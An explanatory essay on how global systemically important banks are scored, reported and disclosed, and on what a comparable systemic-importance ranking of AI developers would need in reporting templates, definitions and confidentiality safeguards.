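# What AI developers would have to report before they could be ranked as global banks are

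## How global banks are scored and listed each year

A global systemically important bank (G-SIB) is a bank whose failure could damage the world financial system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body set up by the G20 group of large economies, publishes a list of G-SIBs every November. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, made up of bank supervisors from many countries, computes the scores behind the list from figures that banks report on a common template.

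The list goes back to the financial crisis of 2008. When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, losses and panic spread through lenders and funds in many countries, and governments put public money into other large banks to stop them failing too. The rescues also created what economists call moral hazard. Depositors and lenders who expect the state to save a bank have little reason to worry about what it does with their money, so the bank can take risks that they would otherwise have punished. According to the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), the scoring method originated in a decision by G20 leaders to seek a way to assess which financial institutions matter most to the system, using both numbers and judgement. The FSB named the first group of banks in November 2011.

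Being listed as a G-SIB is expensive for a bank. According to FSB (2025), a listed bank must hold a larger capital buffer, keep further funding that can absorb losses if it fails, plan for its own winding-up, and accept closer supervision.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook that describes the method, states this explicitly. A high rank therefore does not indicate how well a bank is run, and a prudent, very large bank can rank far above a reckless mid-sized one.

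### Thirteen indicators and one formula

The committee divides systemic importance into five categories, each worth a fifth of the final score. The categories contain thirteen measured quantities, called indicators.

Size has one indicator, total exposures, which is roughly everything the bank owns or has lent, plus a share of what it has promised to lend. Interconnectedness has three indicators: the bank's claims on other financial institutions, its debts to them, and the securities (bonds, shares and the like) that it has issued. The reasoning is that financial trouble spreads through contracts, so the failure of a bank with many contracts inside the financial system can cause more firms to fail.

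Substitutability measures how hard it would be for customers to get the same service elsewhere. Its four indicators are the payments a bank makes in a year, the assets it holds in safekeeping for clients (custody), the new share and bond issues it brings to market (underwriting), and its trading volume. Complexity reflects the time and money authorities would need to wind down a failed bank. It covers over-the-counter derivatives, securities held for trading or available for sale, and "Level 3" assets. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties agree privately or clear through a central counterparty instead of trading on an exchange. Level 3 assets are those the bank has to value using its own estimates because there are no observable market inputs. The last category, cross-jurisdictional activity, consists of the bank's foreign claims and foreign liabilities.

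These quantities have nothing obvious in common. Nobody can add a year of payments to a stock of hard-to-value assets and get a meaningful sum. The committee gets round this by turning each one into a market share:

**indicator score = (the bank's value ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000**

Each indicator score is the bank's share of the total in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a bank with a 3% share scores 300. The committee then averages the indicator scores within each category, averages the five category scores, and rounds the result to the nearest whole point. Indicators within a category count equally, except that underwriting and trading volume each count half as much as payments or custody.

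The sample, which stands in for the global banking sector, includes the 75 largest banks by total exposures, any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and a few that national supervisors may add. A bank that scores 130 or more is put on the list. If the sample consisted of only 75 identical banks, each would score about 133 (10,000 divided by 75), so the cut-off is very close to an average share of the sample's activity.

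The committee divides scores above the cut-off into buckets 100 points wide. A bank in bucket 1 (130 to 229 points) must hold extra common equity, which is mostly shareholders' money, equal to 1% of its assets, weighted for risk. This surcharge rises to 1.5% in bucket 2, 2% in bucket 3, 2.5% in bucket 4 and 3.5% in bucket 5, which starts at 530 points. The committee set the thresholds so that bucket 5 would be empty, and its higher surcharge is meant to deter banks in bucket 4 from growing further. If a bank reaches bucket 5, the committee will add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5%.

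Because every score is a share, it depends on the other banks' figures as well as the bank's own. A bank can grow and still see its score fall if the others grow faster. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, correcting one bank's data also changes the scores of all the others, since each bank's figures are part of the denominator, the sample total by which the committee divides.

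### The committee's worked example

The Basel Committee illustrates the method with an invented bank. The table gives its figures in billions of euros.

| Category | Indicator | Weight in final score | Bank | Sample total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 2,000 | 80,000 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial institutions | 6.67% | 300 | 10,000 | 300 |
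| | Debts to financial institutions | 6.67% | 100 | 8,000 | 125 |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 200 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Substitutability | Payments | 6.67% | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 500 |
| | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 20,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| | Underwriting | 3.33% | 5 | 5,000 | 10 |
| | Trading volume: fixed income | 3.33% (both parts) | 4,000 | 400,000 | 100 |
| | Trading volume: equities and other | | 9,000 | 300,000 | 300 |
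| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 30,000 | 800,000 | 375 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 200 | 5,000 | 400 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 40 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Foreign claims | 10% | 150 | 20,000 | 75 |
| | Foreign liabilities | 10% | 100 | 20,000 | 50 |

The bank scores 250 for size, 208.33 for interconnectedness, 391.67 for complexity and 62.5 for cross-jurisdictional activity. For substitutability, the two parts of trading volume are first averaged, which gives 200. The category score is then the weighted sum 500 × 1/3 + 2,000 × 1/3 + 10 × 1/6 + 200 × 1/6, or 868.33. Custody accounts for 667 of those points because the bank holds a fifth of all the assets in custody across the sample.

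Here a cap comes in. The committee found in 2013 that the substitutability category was pushing up the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody by more than it had intended, and it limited the category to 500 points. So the invented bank's 868.33 becomes 500, and the final score is

(250 + 208.33 + 500 + 391.67 + 62.5) ÷ 5 = 282.5,

which rounds up to 283. That puts the bank in bucket 2, with a surcharge of 1.5%.

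Without the cap, the same bank would score 356 and land one bucket higher, in bucket 3, at 2%. The cap is probably partly a sensible correction and partly an admission that the formula gave a result its designers didn't like. According to the rulebook chapter, the committee would look for another way to measure substitutability so that it could drop the cap.

### Where supervisors can overrule the score

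Authorities can move a bank up or down, or add one that scores below 130, based on evidence that the thirteen indicators miss. The Basel Committee gives the example of a major restructuring, but it expects such cases to be rare and requires documented, verifiable information. The evidence must concern the impact of a bank's failure, not its probability, and authorities cannot use opinions about how well a country could wind up a failing bank.

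A supervisor that wants a lower requirement for a bank from its own country must make a stronger case than one that wants a higher requirement. An authority from another country must make the stronger case when it wants a higher requirement. The committee's stated reason is that it sets minimum standards. The rule also guards against the temptation, which any international ranking of firms would create, for authorities to protect their own country's leading firms and handicap those of other countries.

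The Basel Committee reviews the scoring method every three years. In October 2026 it opened a consultation on the method and, on the same day, published final amendments to curb window dressing, in which a bank temporarily shrinks a figure around the reporting date (Basel Committee, 2026).

### The list of November 2026

The FSB released its latest list on November 25, 2026. It has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布，5家国有大行组别不变* (亓, 2026). Bucket 5 is empty, as intended, and JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4. Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China are in bucket 3. Seven banks are in bucket 2 and the remaining sixteen are in bucket 1.

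Only two banks changed buckets. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3 and Mitsubishi UFJ Financial Group (MUFG) fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The FSB attributed the moves mainly to changes in the banks' scale and structure, with complexity having the largest effect on scores. Walker's *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas's surcharge rises to 2% and MUFG's falls to 1%.

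Under the rules the FSB describes, a higher surcharge takes effect in January, fourteen months after the list is published, which for BNP Paribas means January 2028. A lower surcharge applies immediately unless national authorities delay it. Because most banks report figures for the end of December, the surcharge BNP Paribas must meet in 2028 will be based on its business about two years earlier.

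### Why anyone would rank AI developers

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which a program changes gradually to improve the outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. Developers train a given version once or a few times, but inference happens at every use, so its total cost grows with the number of users and the amount of work they give the model. Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can deploy a model to the public, sell access to other companies, or keep it for its own staff, which is called internal deployment.

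Much of the debate about AI rules has focused on regulating individual models, often with a threshold for the computation used in training. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for regulating large developers instead, partly because training computation is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. A developer can get better results from the same trained model by using more computation at inference, and a threshold that made sense one year can be out of date the next. They also argued that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its models and research from theft, or what it does with a model before release. Rules that apply to released models come too late to address those risks. A trigger based on the firm, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, would also exempt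 start-ups and university groups.

Bank regulators calculate the global systemically important bank (G-SIB) score for the whole consolidated group, including subsidiaries, rather than for individual loan books.

One fair objection to the firm-based view is that a spending trigger would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. That is a serious gap for safety rules, but it matters less for a ranking of systemic importance. Such a ranking would also miss that company, just as the G-SIB list misses a small reckless bank, because it would measure only how much of the world would be affected if something went wrong at a given company.

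Failure is harder to define for an AI developer than for a bank, which fails when it can't pay what it owes. An AI developer could go bankrupt, suffer a long outage, have a model stolen, or deploy one that does harm on its own, and each of these would hurt different people in different ways. The number of companies that depend on a developer's service is a good indicator of the harm an outage would do, but a poor indicator of the harm from a theft. The Basel Committee had a recent and vivid example of bank failure to work from, whereas a score for AI developers would need an agreed definition of failure before anyone could choose its indicators.

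No public authority ranks AI developers by systemic importance today, and there appears to be no published proposal to score them with a formula like the one for G-SIBs. The arithmetic could easily be applied to them. A developer with a fifth of the sample's yearly inference computation would score 2,000 on that indicator, as the invented bank does on custody. But the threshold of 130 would be too low, because ten developers would average 1,000 points and nearly all of them would be listed. Concentration would also be a problem from the start. A company with half of all users would score 5,000 on that indicator, and the designers would soon be debating their own cap on scores.

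## What a standardized template settles

The formula divides one bank's figure by the total for all banks, and the resulting share is meaningful only if all the banks counted the same thing. The same would be true for AI developers. If two of them each reported 500 million users, but one counted registered accounts and the other counted people who used a product in December, the formula would give them the same score.

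With a standardized template, an outside body rather than the firm decides what to count, in which unit, for which subsidiaries and partners (the reporting perimeter), at which date or over which period, and how to mark missing or estimated figures. If any of these choices is left open, two firms can report honestly and still produce figures that aren't comparable, and a firm can pick whichever reading gives it the lower score. The Basel Committee's instructions for banks run to 59 pages and still leave a few of these choices open.

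### Inside the workbook

The template is an Excel workbook with a single sheet for data. Every figure has its own code, such as GSIB1074 for assets under custody. The code stays the same when the committee moves the row in a later year, so analysts can follow an item over time. Banks must fill in the yellow cells, and supervisors complete the red ones. Green cells hold optional comments and data that banks supply on a best-efforts basis. Banks may not alter the sheet or copy its cells into a file of their own.

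The national supervisor chooses the reporting currency, which normally stays the same from year to year. The bank chooses whether to report in ones, thousands or millions and must use that unit throughout. The Basel Committee calculates the scores from euro amounts. For the end-2025 exercise, it applies the exchange rate of December 31, 2025 to every bank's indicators, whatever day the bank's financial year ended. If banks could pick their own rates, a swing in the dollar could change their ranking without any change in their business.

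The template is strictest about missing data. An empty cell could mean that the bank has none of the item, doesn't know the amount, or forgot to enter it, so the sheet displays a prompt until the bank enters a value. Text such as "n/a" triggers an error message. A bank may enter zero only if it has no such activity, and it must then select "Confirmed zero" from a menu beside the cell. For an estimate, it selects "Estimated value" and briefly explains its method. The sheet also checks that entries are logically consistent. For instance, a bank's short positions against its shares in other financial firms cannot exceed the value of those shares. If any cell used to calculate an indicator contains an error, the sheet does not calculate that indicator.

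The committee breaks its own rule about zeros when a bank can't split its holdings of other institutions' securities, or the securities it has issued itself, by type. The bank enters 0 in the cells it can't fill, puts the available total in another row and explains this in a comment. This doesn't affect the score, because the rows are added together, but a researcher who downloads the rows without the comments will find zeros that mean "unknown".

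### Payments, rule by rule

The Basel Committee takes five dense paragraphs to define payments activity, even though it looks like one of the simplest indicators, the amount of money a bank sent in a year. The total is the sum of twelve cells, one for each listed currency. The main rules follow.

| Question | Rule for end-2025 data |
|---|---|
| Which payments count? | Cash payments sent through large-value payment systems (networks for big transfers between banks) or through an agent bank |
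| Do retail payments count? | Only if they also pass through a large-value system or an agent bank |
| Incoming or outgoing? | Outgoing only |
| Payments made for customers? | Yes, unless the customer is itself a direct member of the system and uses its own bank code |
| Payments inside the group? | No |
| Before or after offsetting? | Before, except for payments into one currency-settlement system; retail payments may be net |
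| Which day counts? | The settlement date if the bank has both dates readily available; otherwise the trade date will do, used consistently |
| Which exchange rate? | The yearly average published by the BIS, or a consistent series of daily rates that the bank selects |

Some of the template's rules can completely change the figure a bank reports. For example, when two banks each send the other €100 million, each reports €100 million if payments are counted before offsetting, and zero if they are counted after.

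Trading volume is similarly easy to miscount. Suppose a client buys a security worth 100. If the banking group bought it on the market on the client's behalf, the group reports 100. If the group bought it for its own account and later sold it to the client, it reports 200, because it made a purchase and a sale. Transfers between the group's subsidiaries add nothing in either case.

The template still leaves a bank some freedom in how it reports payments. The bank can choose between two exchange-rate methods, and if it can't exclude payments within its own group, it may report a figure it knows is too high, with a comment. According to the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the sampled banks' payments for end-2025 total about €3,264 trillion, so a bank that overcounted by €1 trillion would add only about a fifth of a point to its final score.

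Level 3 assets are different because the whole sample has only €753 billion of them. A bank that classed another €10 billion of assets as Level 3 would raise its final score by eight or nine points, enough to push a bank near a boundary into the next bucket. An asset belongs in Level 3 if any significant input to its valuation is unobservable, and under the accounting guidance that the Basel Committee reprints, the bank itself judges what is significant. Loose definitions therefore distort scores most where the sample total is small. A score for AI developers would have the same weakness on any indicator for which only a few companies had much to report.

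### Where the group ends

Since the score covers the whole group, banks exclude dealings between its parts. The Basel Committee gives the example of a bank with assets of €40, including a €3 stake in its insurance subsidiary and a €1 loan to it. The insurer has assets of €20, of which €3 come from dealings with the bank. The group's assets are €53, which is the bank's €40 plus the insurer's €17 of outside assets, minus the €3 stake and the €1 loan. Simply adding the two balance sheets would give €60 and overstate the group's size by 13%.

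Banks count their insurance subsidiaries in full for only six of the thirteen indicators: total exposures, claims on financial institutions, debts to them, securities outstanding, over-the-counter derivatives and Level 3 assets. For the other seven, banks include whatever their supervisors include when applying capital rules. In some countries that is the whole insurer, and in others only the bank's investment in it. The template therefore allows two groups with identical insurance subsidiaries to report different trading volumes because they have their headquarters in different countries.

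A similar problem would arise when an AI developer offers its models through another company's cloud service. A template's designers would have to decide which company reports that use, and the reporting perimeter that suits counting users might not suit measuring computation.

A template also has to define the counterparty to each contract. For interconnectedness, the Basel Committee counts hedge funds, pension funds and state-owned commercial banks as financial institutions but leaves out central banks and stock exchanges. Banks classify these claims by the immediate counterparty, so an investment in a mutual fund is a claim on the fund, whatever the fund owns. For foreign claims, they go by the guarantor if there is one, so a German bank's loan to a German company counts as foreign if a French firm has guaranteed it.

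### From January to November

For most banks, the reference date of the latest exercise was December 31, 2025. Banks report amounts outstanding, such as securities or loans, as of that date, and payments, underwriting and trading for the preceding twelve months. A group that merged with another during the year reports the combined activity of both.

Banks' reporting dates differ because the Basel Committee accepts any financial year that ends between July 1, 2025 and June 30, 2026. A bank that closes its books in March reports its March 2026 position, and supervisors may let banks with a June year-end use December figures. The sample total therefore adds balances from different months, even though they are all converted at one exchange rate.

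The committee issued its instructions on January 20, 2026, when the year they covered was already over for most banks. Banks can manage this because the template changes little from year to year, and the committee announces some changes a year ahead. For example, it has announced that payments in Swedish kronor will drop out of the indicator for end-2026. A first template for AI developers would have to come out earlier, because a company that hasn't logged its computation or users in the required way may be unable to reconstruct the figures afterwards.

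Banks with total exposures above €200 billion, and any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, have to publish their indicators within four months of the end of their financial year, which is the end of April for a December year-end. A bank that crosses the threshold for the first time may have until July. National supervisors collect the workbooks and forward them to the committee's secretariat, which does not deal with the banks directly. The data go through a quality review from June to August, according to the Basel Committee. If a bank restates its published figures, the secretariat needs a revised template by July 31. The committee calculates the scores in August, and the FSB published the resulting list on November 25.

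The scores need a summer cut-off to become final, because each correction shifts them all. Later corrections are still published but don't change that year's scores. The Basel Committee asks banks to keep the figures used in the official calculation available too. It notes that differences between the published and scored figures have usually been too small to move a bank to another bucket.

### From instructions to legal duty

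The Basel Committee cannot compel banks to do anything. It acknowledges in its instructions that parts of the exercise are voluntary in some jurisdictions, where supervisors have to estimate the figures of banks that don't report. A duty to report is binding only if a legislature or regulator writes it into its own rules.

The Basel Committee has drafted a disclosure standard in *Macroprudential supervisory measures*, a chapter of its rulebook. Banks may choose the layout in which they publish the thirteen indicators, but they must use the template's definitions, and the published numbers must match those they sent to supervisors.

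In the United States, banks report on a separate form, the FR Y-15. According to the *Systemic Risk Report* page of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the form applies to American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets and to foreign banks with at least $100 billion in US assets. In a chain of holding companies, only the top one files. Since mid-2016 these firms have filed every quarter, within 50 days of the end of March, June and September and within 65 days of the end of December. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the requirement's legal basis includes the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis.

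The Federal Reserve uses the form's figures for the Basel score, and also to examine proposed mergers and decide which set of rules a large bank must follow. It calculates a second score for each American G-SIB, which replaces the substitutability category with a measure of short-term borrowing from sources other than ordinary depositors. It then applies whichever score gives the higher surcharge.

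The second score multiplies most indicators by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by a yearly sample total. A bank can predict it more easily because its rivals' figures no longer matter, but growth and inflation raise the score even if the bank's place in the system hasn't changed. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined second scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their combined Basel-style scores fell by 3%. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2, then adjust them each year for growth in the American economy, and to use averages for several indicators. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the Fed was preparing to complete its changes to the surcharge rules on December 1. Fixed coefficients would probably be a poor choice for AI developers,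 because the use of AI is growing so much faster than bank balance sheets that a threshold could be out of date within a year or two.

American data can also include two official values for the same bank and date. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US bank regulators, publishes files that combine all FR Y-15 submissions. It stops adding revisions to these files in July or August, according to its *FR Y-15 Snapshots Reports*, so a later correction appears in the bank's own record but not in the combined file.

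In the European Union, Article 441 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires G-SIBs, which EU law calls global systemically important institutions, to disclose their indicator values every year. The regulation binds banks directly in every member state.

### How the template has changed

The instructions grew from 29 pages for end-2012 data to 58 for end-2016 and 65 for end-2022, and have since shrunk slightly each year, according to the Basel Committee. One would expect instructions to grow when banks keep running into cases that the existing text doesn't cover.

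The biggest revision dates from 2018 and first applied to end-2021 data. The committee added trading volume as an indicator, included insurance subsidiaries in some of the other indicators and redefined foreign claims and liabilities to match existing BIS banking statistics. In the sample totals for 2021, claims on financial institutions rose by 21%, after growing by 0.1% the year before, and foreign liabilities rose by 22%, after growing by 1%. Business growth and exchange rates must explain some of these increases, but the new definitions probably explain a good part of them.

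A break like this distorts comparisons over time more than the ranking. All the banks switched definitions in the same exercise, so each bank's share was still calculated from figures that used the same definitions. A new template can therefore start with some wrong definitions, as long as every firm moves to the corrected version in the same year.

For end-2025 the Basel Committee removed thirteen items from its reporting template, including payments in Brazilian reals, Norwegian kroner and Russian rubles. None of the thirteen counted toward a bank's score. The template includes many unscored items, partly so that the committee can test changes before making them. One current trial would change a sentence about derivatives that pass through a central counterparty, the clearing house that stands between buyer and seller. The existing wording covers cases where a bank guarantees the clearing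 house's performance to a client, while the trial wording instead has the bank guaranteeing the client's performance to the clearing house. Banks now report totals under both versions so that the committee can see how much the new wording would change their scores before deciding whether to adopt it.

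## Which data stay confidential and which are published

The Basel Committee requires large banks to publish only their thirteen indicators, a small part of what they enter in the template. The banks also report payments in each currency, unscored items and trial figures on derivatives to supervisors, but don't have to publish them.

### Who sees what

Section 2.7 of the Basel Committee's instructions requires the committee's secretariat to keep confidential the raw data it receives from national supervisors, which are the detailed items that add up to each indicator. The secretariat shares these data, including the banks' names, with one small working group. The thirteen indicators may circulate more widely, because the committee plans to calculate the scores from figures that banks disclose anyway.

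Banks publish those indicators themselves, using a disclosure form called Template GSIB1. It is far shorter than the workbook, with one value for each indicator and two for trading volume. G-SIBs and other very large banks must publish their indicators. The version of the template that the Basel Committee will bring into effect on January 1, 2027 also covers any bank that a supervisor added to the sample by judgement. A bank must state the reference date and link to its previous disclosure, and it may add notes on estimates or mergers.

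A national authority can also require its banks to publish the full breakdown, so how much raw data stays confidential depends on the country. The United States discloses more than the Basel minimum, since the FFIEC publishes combined files of the FR Y-15 forms.

| Layer | Example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | A bank's payments in each of twelve currencies | The bank, its supervisor, the secretariat and a small working group, unless national rules require publication |
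| Indicators | The bank's total payments for the year | Everyone; the bank publishes them |
| Denominators, cut-off and bucket thresholds | €3,264 trillion in payments; 130 points | Everyone; the Basel Committee publishes them |
| The list | 29 banks and their buckets | Everyone; the FSB publishes it |

Some banks publish indicators without getting a score. American Express and Volkswagen Financial Services, for example, were large enough that they had to disclose their end-2025 figures, but they are outside the main sample, so the denominators don't include them.

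Anyone can use the indicators and denominators to repeat the committee's calculations. The sample's total exposures for end-2025 were €110,585 billion, so a bank with exposures of €3,000 billion scores 271 points for size. A bank close to a bucket boundary can work out that roughly €55 billion of extra exposures would add one point to its final score, if other banks' figures stayed the same. Outsiders can also see where supervisors overruled the formula, because the bank is then in a bucket that doesn't match its score.

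People who see only the published totals can't check whether a bank added up its indicators correctly. If a bank wrongly left out some of its dollar payments, the published total would be too low, and only someone with the raw data would have much chance of noticing. Confidentiality probably makes banks more willing to supply rough estimates and trial figures, which investors might treat as firm results if they were published. It also keeps rivals from seeing the details of a bank's lending to and borrowing from other financial firms.

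These layers became public one after another. When the first two lists came out, in 2011 and 2012, outsiders had the names and the method but not the sample totals needed to apply it. The committee then fixed the cut-off and bucket thresholds using end-2012 data. The denominators and bank-by-bank indicators on the Basel Committee's website go back to end-2013, and its dashboard of scores starts in 2014. The surcharges only began to apply in 2016, so banks could check the figures before the list raised their capital requirements. The supporting data now come out with the names, and in 2025 the committee published the denominators, indicators and thresholds to accompany that year's list (Basel Committee, 2025).

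### Why insurers no longer have a public list

Authorities kept scoring insurers after they stopped publishing a list of the systemically important ones. The FSB first named global systemically important insurers in 2013, using a method from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), and updated the list every year through 2016. The last list had nine companies, according to Insurance Journal (2018): Aegon, Allianz, American International Group (AIG), Aviva, AXA, MetLife, Ping An, Prudential Financial of the United States and the separate British company Prudential.

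The FSB skipped the exercise in 2017 and 2018 (FSB 2022). In 2019 it formally suspended the list, effective from the start of 2020. It abolished the list in December 2022 and later confirmed that decision (FSB 2025).

The supervisors' official reason is that a list of individual companies misses much of the danger. IAIS (2025) argues that systemic risk can also come from what many insurers do together. If they all hold similar bonds and sell them at the same time to raise cash, prices fall and other firms lose money, even if no single insurer is very large. Asia Insurance Review reports that the supervisors also wanted to move away from a "binary" approach, in which a few named companies faced extra measures and the rest faced none.

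Companies on the list were due to hold extra capital from January 2019. Insurers also lobbied heavily, arguing that they had played no major role in the financial crisis. The US government's $182 billion rescue of AIG in September 2008 complicates that argument, but the industry replied that AIG's losses came from complex products linked to home loans, not from ordinary insurance.

American officials also seem to have wanted to drop the list. Insurance Journal (2017) carried a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that the US Treasury had pressed the FSB to ease up on insurers. *Insurers want clarity not compromise on G-Sii list*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, reported that US representatives on the FSB were refusing to endorse a list for 2017. The supervisors' argument about shared risks is good, but they didn't finish the replacement framework until November 2019, two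 years after the FSB had stopped updating the list. The timing suggests that politics mattered at least as much as the argument.

The IAIS still collects data from 57 of the largest international insurance groups and scores each one on thirteen indicators. According to the IAIS's *Global Monitoring Exercise* (2025), an insurer normally qualifies if it has more than $70 billion in assets and earns at least 5% of its premiums abroad, or if it has more than $235 billion and earns any premiums abroad. The main score divides each insurer's figures by fixed totals from end-2024, so, like the Federal Reserve's second score for banks, it doesn't depend on other insurers' current figures. The IAIS also calculates a relative ranking from each year's totals.

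Every year the IAIS sends the FSB a confidential report with the insurers' scores and ranks. Each insurer receives its own indicator scores, along with the median and spread for the group. The IAIS publishes the sample totals, the formulas, the template and an analysis of trends, but does not name the insurers.

An outsider can calculate little of an insurer's overall score from published data. An insurer with $1 trillion in assets would score about 518 points on the assets indicator, but the indicators of size and foreign business together carry only 11% of the weight. Most of the other indicators depend on detailed items such as short-term funding and certain derivatives. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors also uses a set score to identify a serious threat to global financial stability, but doesn't give the number in its description of the exercise.

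So the public can't tell which insurer ranks highest or whether any is close to the danger level. Some results for the sector as a whole are public. For example, insurers' scores remain significantly lower than banks', according to Insurancebiz's *IAIS Report 2025*.

The insurance industry raised a related problem when the IAIS consulted on changes to the method in 2025. The IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments* (2025) records an objection from the Geneva Association, an international insurance association, that the proposals altered weights and denominators without supporting data. Insurance Europe, a European trade body, made the same complaint. Insurers, who had fought for years to get rid of the public list, found it hard to work out what a change in the private scores would do.

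The FSB still publishes a list of insurers, but for a different purpose. *Insurers Subject to Resolution Standards* lists 17 companies whose supervisors require plans for winding them up, four more than in 2024. The FSB states that being on the list does not mean a company is systemically important, though a reader could easily mistake it for a new ranking. It includes six of the nine insurers from 2016, all but Aegon, Ping An and the British Prudential.

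The private system has advantages. Publicly naming a company as systemically important can lead its creditors to expect a government rescue, which is the moral hazard that made the bank rescues so troubling. In private, supervisors can also discuss an insurer's rapid growth without alarming its customers. The FSB has still kept the right to say publicly that an insurer is systemically important.

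The insurance case suggests that scoring AI developers doesn't require publishing the results. Keeping the results private wouldn't spare developers much work, since insurers still fill in a template every year. Whether to publish depends on who is supposed to act on the ranking. A regulator could use a confidential score to impose stricter duties on a developer, but a hospital deciding whether it needs a second AI supplier would have to know which developers ranked highest.

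### When a total reveals its parts

Publishing the denominators is fairly harmless when each is a total across 75 banks. It becomes a problem when only a few firms contribute to the total, as would be likely for AI developers.

Suppose developers A, B and C report yearly inference computation of 60, 36 and 4 in some common unit, and the body that computes the scores publishes the total of 100. B can subtract its own 36 and learn that A's figure is at most 64, which is less than 7% above the true 60. If B also knows that C's figure is below 5, it can place A's between 59 and 64.

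Statistical offices face the same difficulty when they publish figures for an industry with only a few companies. Many of them use the p-percent rule: they choose a percentage p and withhold a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p percent. They only need to test how closely the second-largest firm can estimate the largest, because no other firm can get a closer estimate. In the example, A can work out that B has at most 40, which is 11% too high, and C can only work out that A has at most 96. The test is:

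**withhold the total if (total − largest − second largest) < p% of the largest**

Here the left side is 100 − 60 − 36 = 4. An office with a 10% rule would withhold the total, because 4 is less than 10% of 60, which is 6. With a 5% rule the limit would be 3, so the office could publish the total.

If 75 banks were of equal size, subtracting two of them from the total would leave 73 times the size of any one bank, so the rule would never matter. Some insurance totals may be closer to the limit. The IAIS publishes a total of only $1.7 billion for one specialised group of premiums, and if two or three insurers wrote nearly all of that business, they could already estimate each other's figures.

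Publishing scores for each indicator would reveal more than publishing the total. If B sees that its 36 units earned 3,600 points, it can work out that the total is 100 and, from A's score of 6,000, that A has exactly 60 units. B could work out the total even from a private report of its own score, like the ones insurers receive.

An exact final score can also reveal a hidden indicator. The Basel Committee's invented bank has a final score of 283 and scores of 250, 208.33, 391.67 and 62.5 in four of the five categories. Someone who didn't know the fifth could multiply 283 by five, subtract the other four scores and get 502.5, which is close to the true value of 500 after the cap. If an authority withheld developers' computation but published everything else, readers could estimate the computation closely.

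### Ways to publish less

One remedy is to publish the total as a range, and another is to publish only each firm's bucket. The table shows what B would learn in each case, assuming that buckets are 2,000 points wide and the lowest starts at 1,000.

| Published figure | What B can infer about A (true figure 60) | What B can check about its own score (3,600) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total of 100 | At most 64 | The exact score |
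| Total between 90 and 110 | At most 74 | That it lies between 3,273 and 4,000 |
| Buckets only | Between 36 and 84 | Nothing |

With the range, B's estimate of A could be 23% too high, which satisfies a 10% rule, and B can still check roughly whether its own score is right. But the authority would have to fix the ranges in advance, because if it simply added and subtracted 10 from the true total each year, anyone could find the total by taking the midpoint.

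Buckets hide more. B has 36 units and is in the bucket from 3,000 to 4,999 points, so the total could be anywhere from 72 to 120. A is in the bucket from 5,000 to 6,999, so it could have anywhere from 36 to 84 units. But B can't check its own placement and has to trust whoever calculated it. Buckets also reveal more when a firm moves between them, because everyone then knows it has recently crossed a boundary.

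With delay, the authority publishes exact figures, but only once they have lost much of their commercial value. If A's computation tripled every year, a figure two years old would be a ninth of the current one. B could still extrapolate from it, perhaps using its own growth as a guide, but the estimate would be much less accurate. But the public would be checking a ranking that had probably already changed.

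The most technical option is to compute the total without anyone seeing the individual figures. Emmanuel Abbe, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed this for financial firms in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2012). Their protocols use secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods in which several parties calculate a joint result from scrambled inputs. The protocols can produce totals, correlations and measures of concentration without a trusted third party.

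In a simple version with three developers, each splits its figure into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. In every sum, only the last three digits count.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure (60) | 512 | 803 | 745 |
| B's figure (36) | 271 | 118 | 647 |
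| C's figure (4) | 930 | 455 | 619 |
| Announced sum | 713 | 376 | 011 |

A's pieces add up to 2,060, or 060 after dropping the first digit. The three announced sums add up to 1,100, which becomes 100, the correct total. B has seen only one piece from A, 803, which on its own could belong to any figure.

This doesn't solve the problem that the p-percent rule addresses, because B still learns that the total is 100 and can subtract its own 36. The method protects the figures during the calculation, but the result can reveal them. A more elaborate protocol could reveal only the buckets, and B would then learn no more than from published buckets.

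Scrambled inputs also make mistakes and lies harder to catch. If A entered 30 instead of 60, every score would be wrong and nobody else could see A's figure to check it. For banks, the summer quality review depends on people seeing the data. The method would therefore make more sense between governments than between companies. If national authorities were unwilling to share their developers' figures directly, each could check its own and enter them into the joint calculation. A country with a single large developer would still have the same problem, because its national figure would be that company's figure.

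### Trade secrets, security and the public's claim to know

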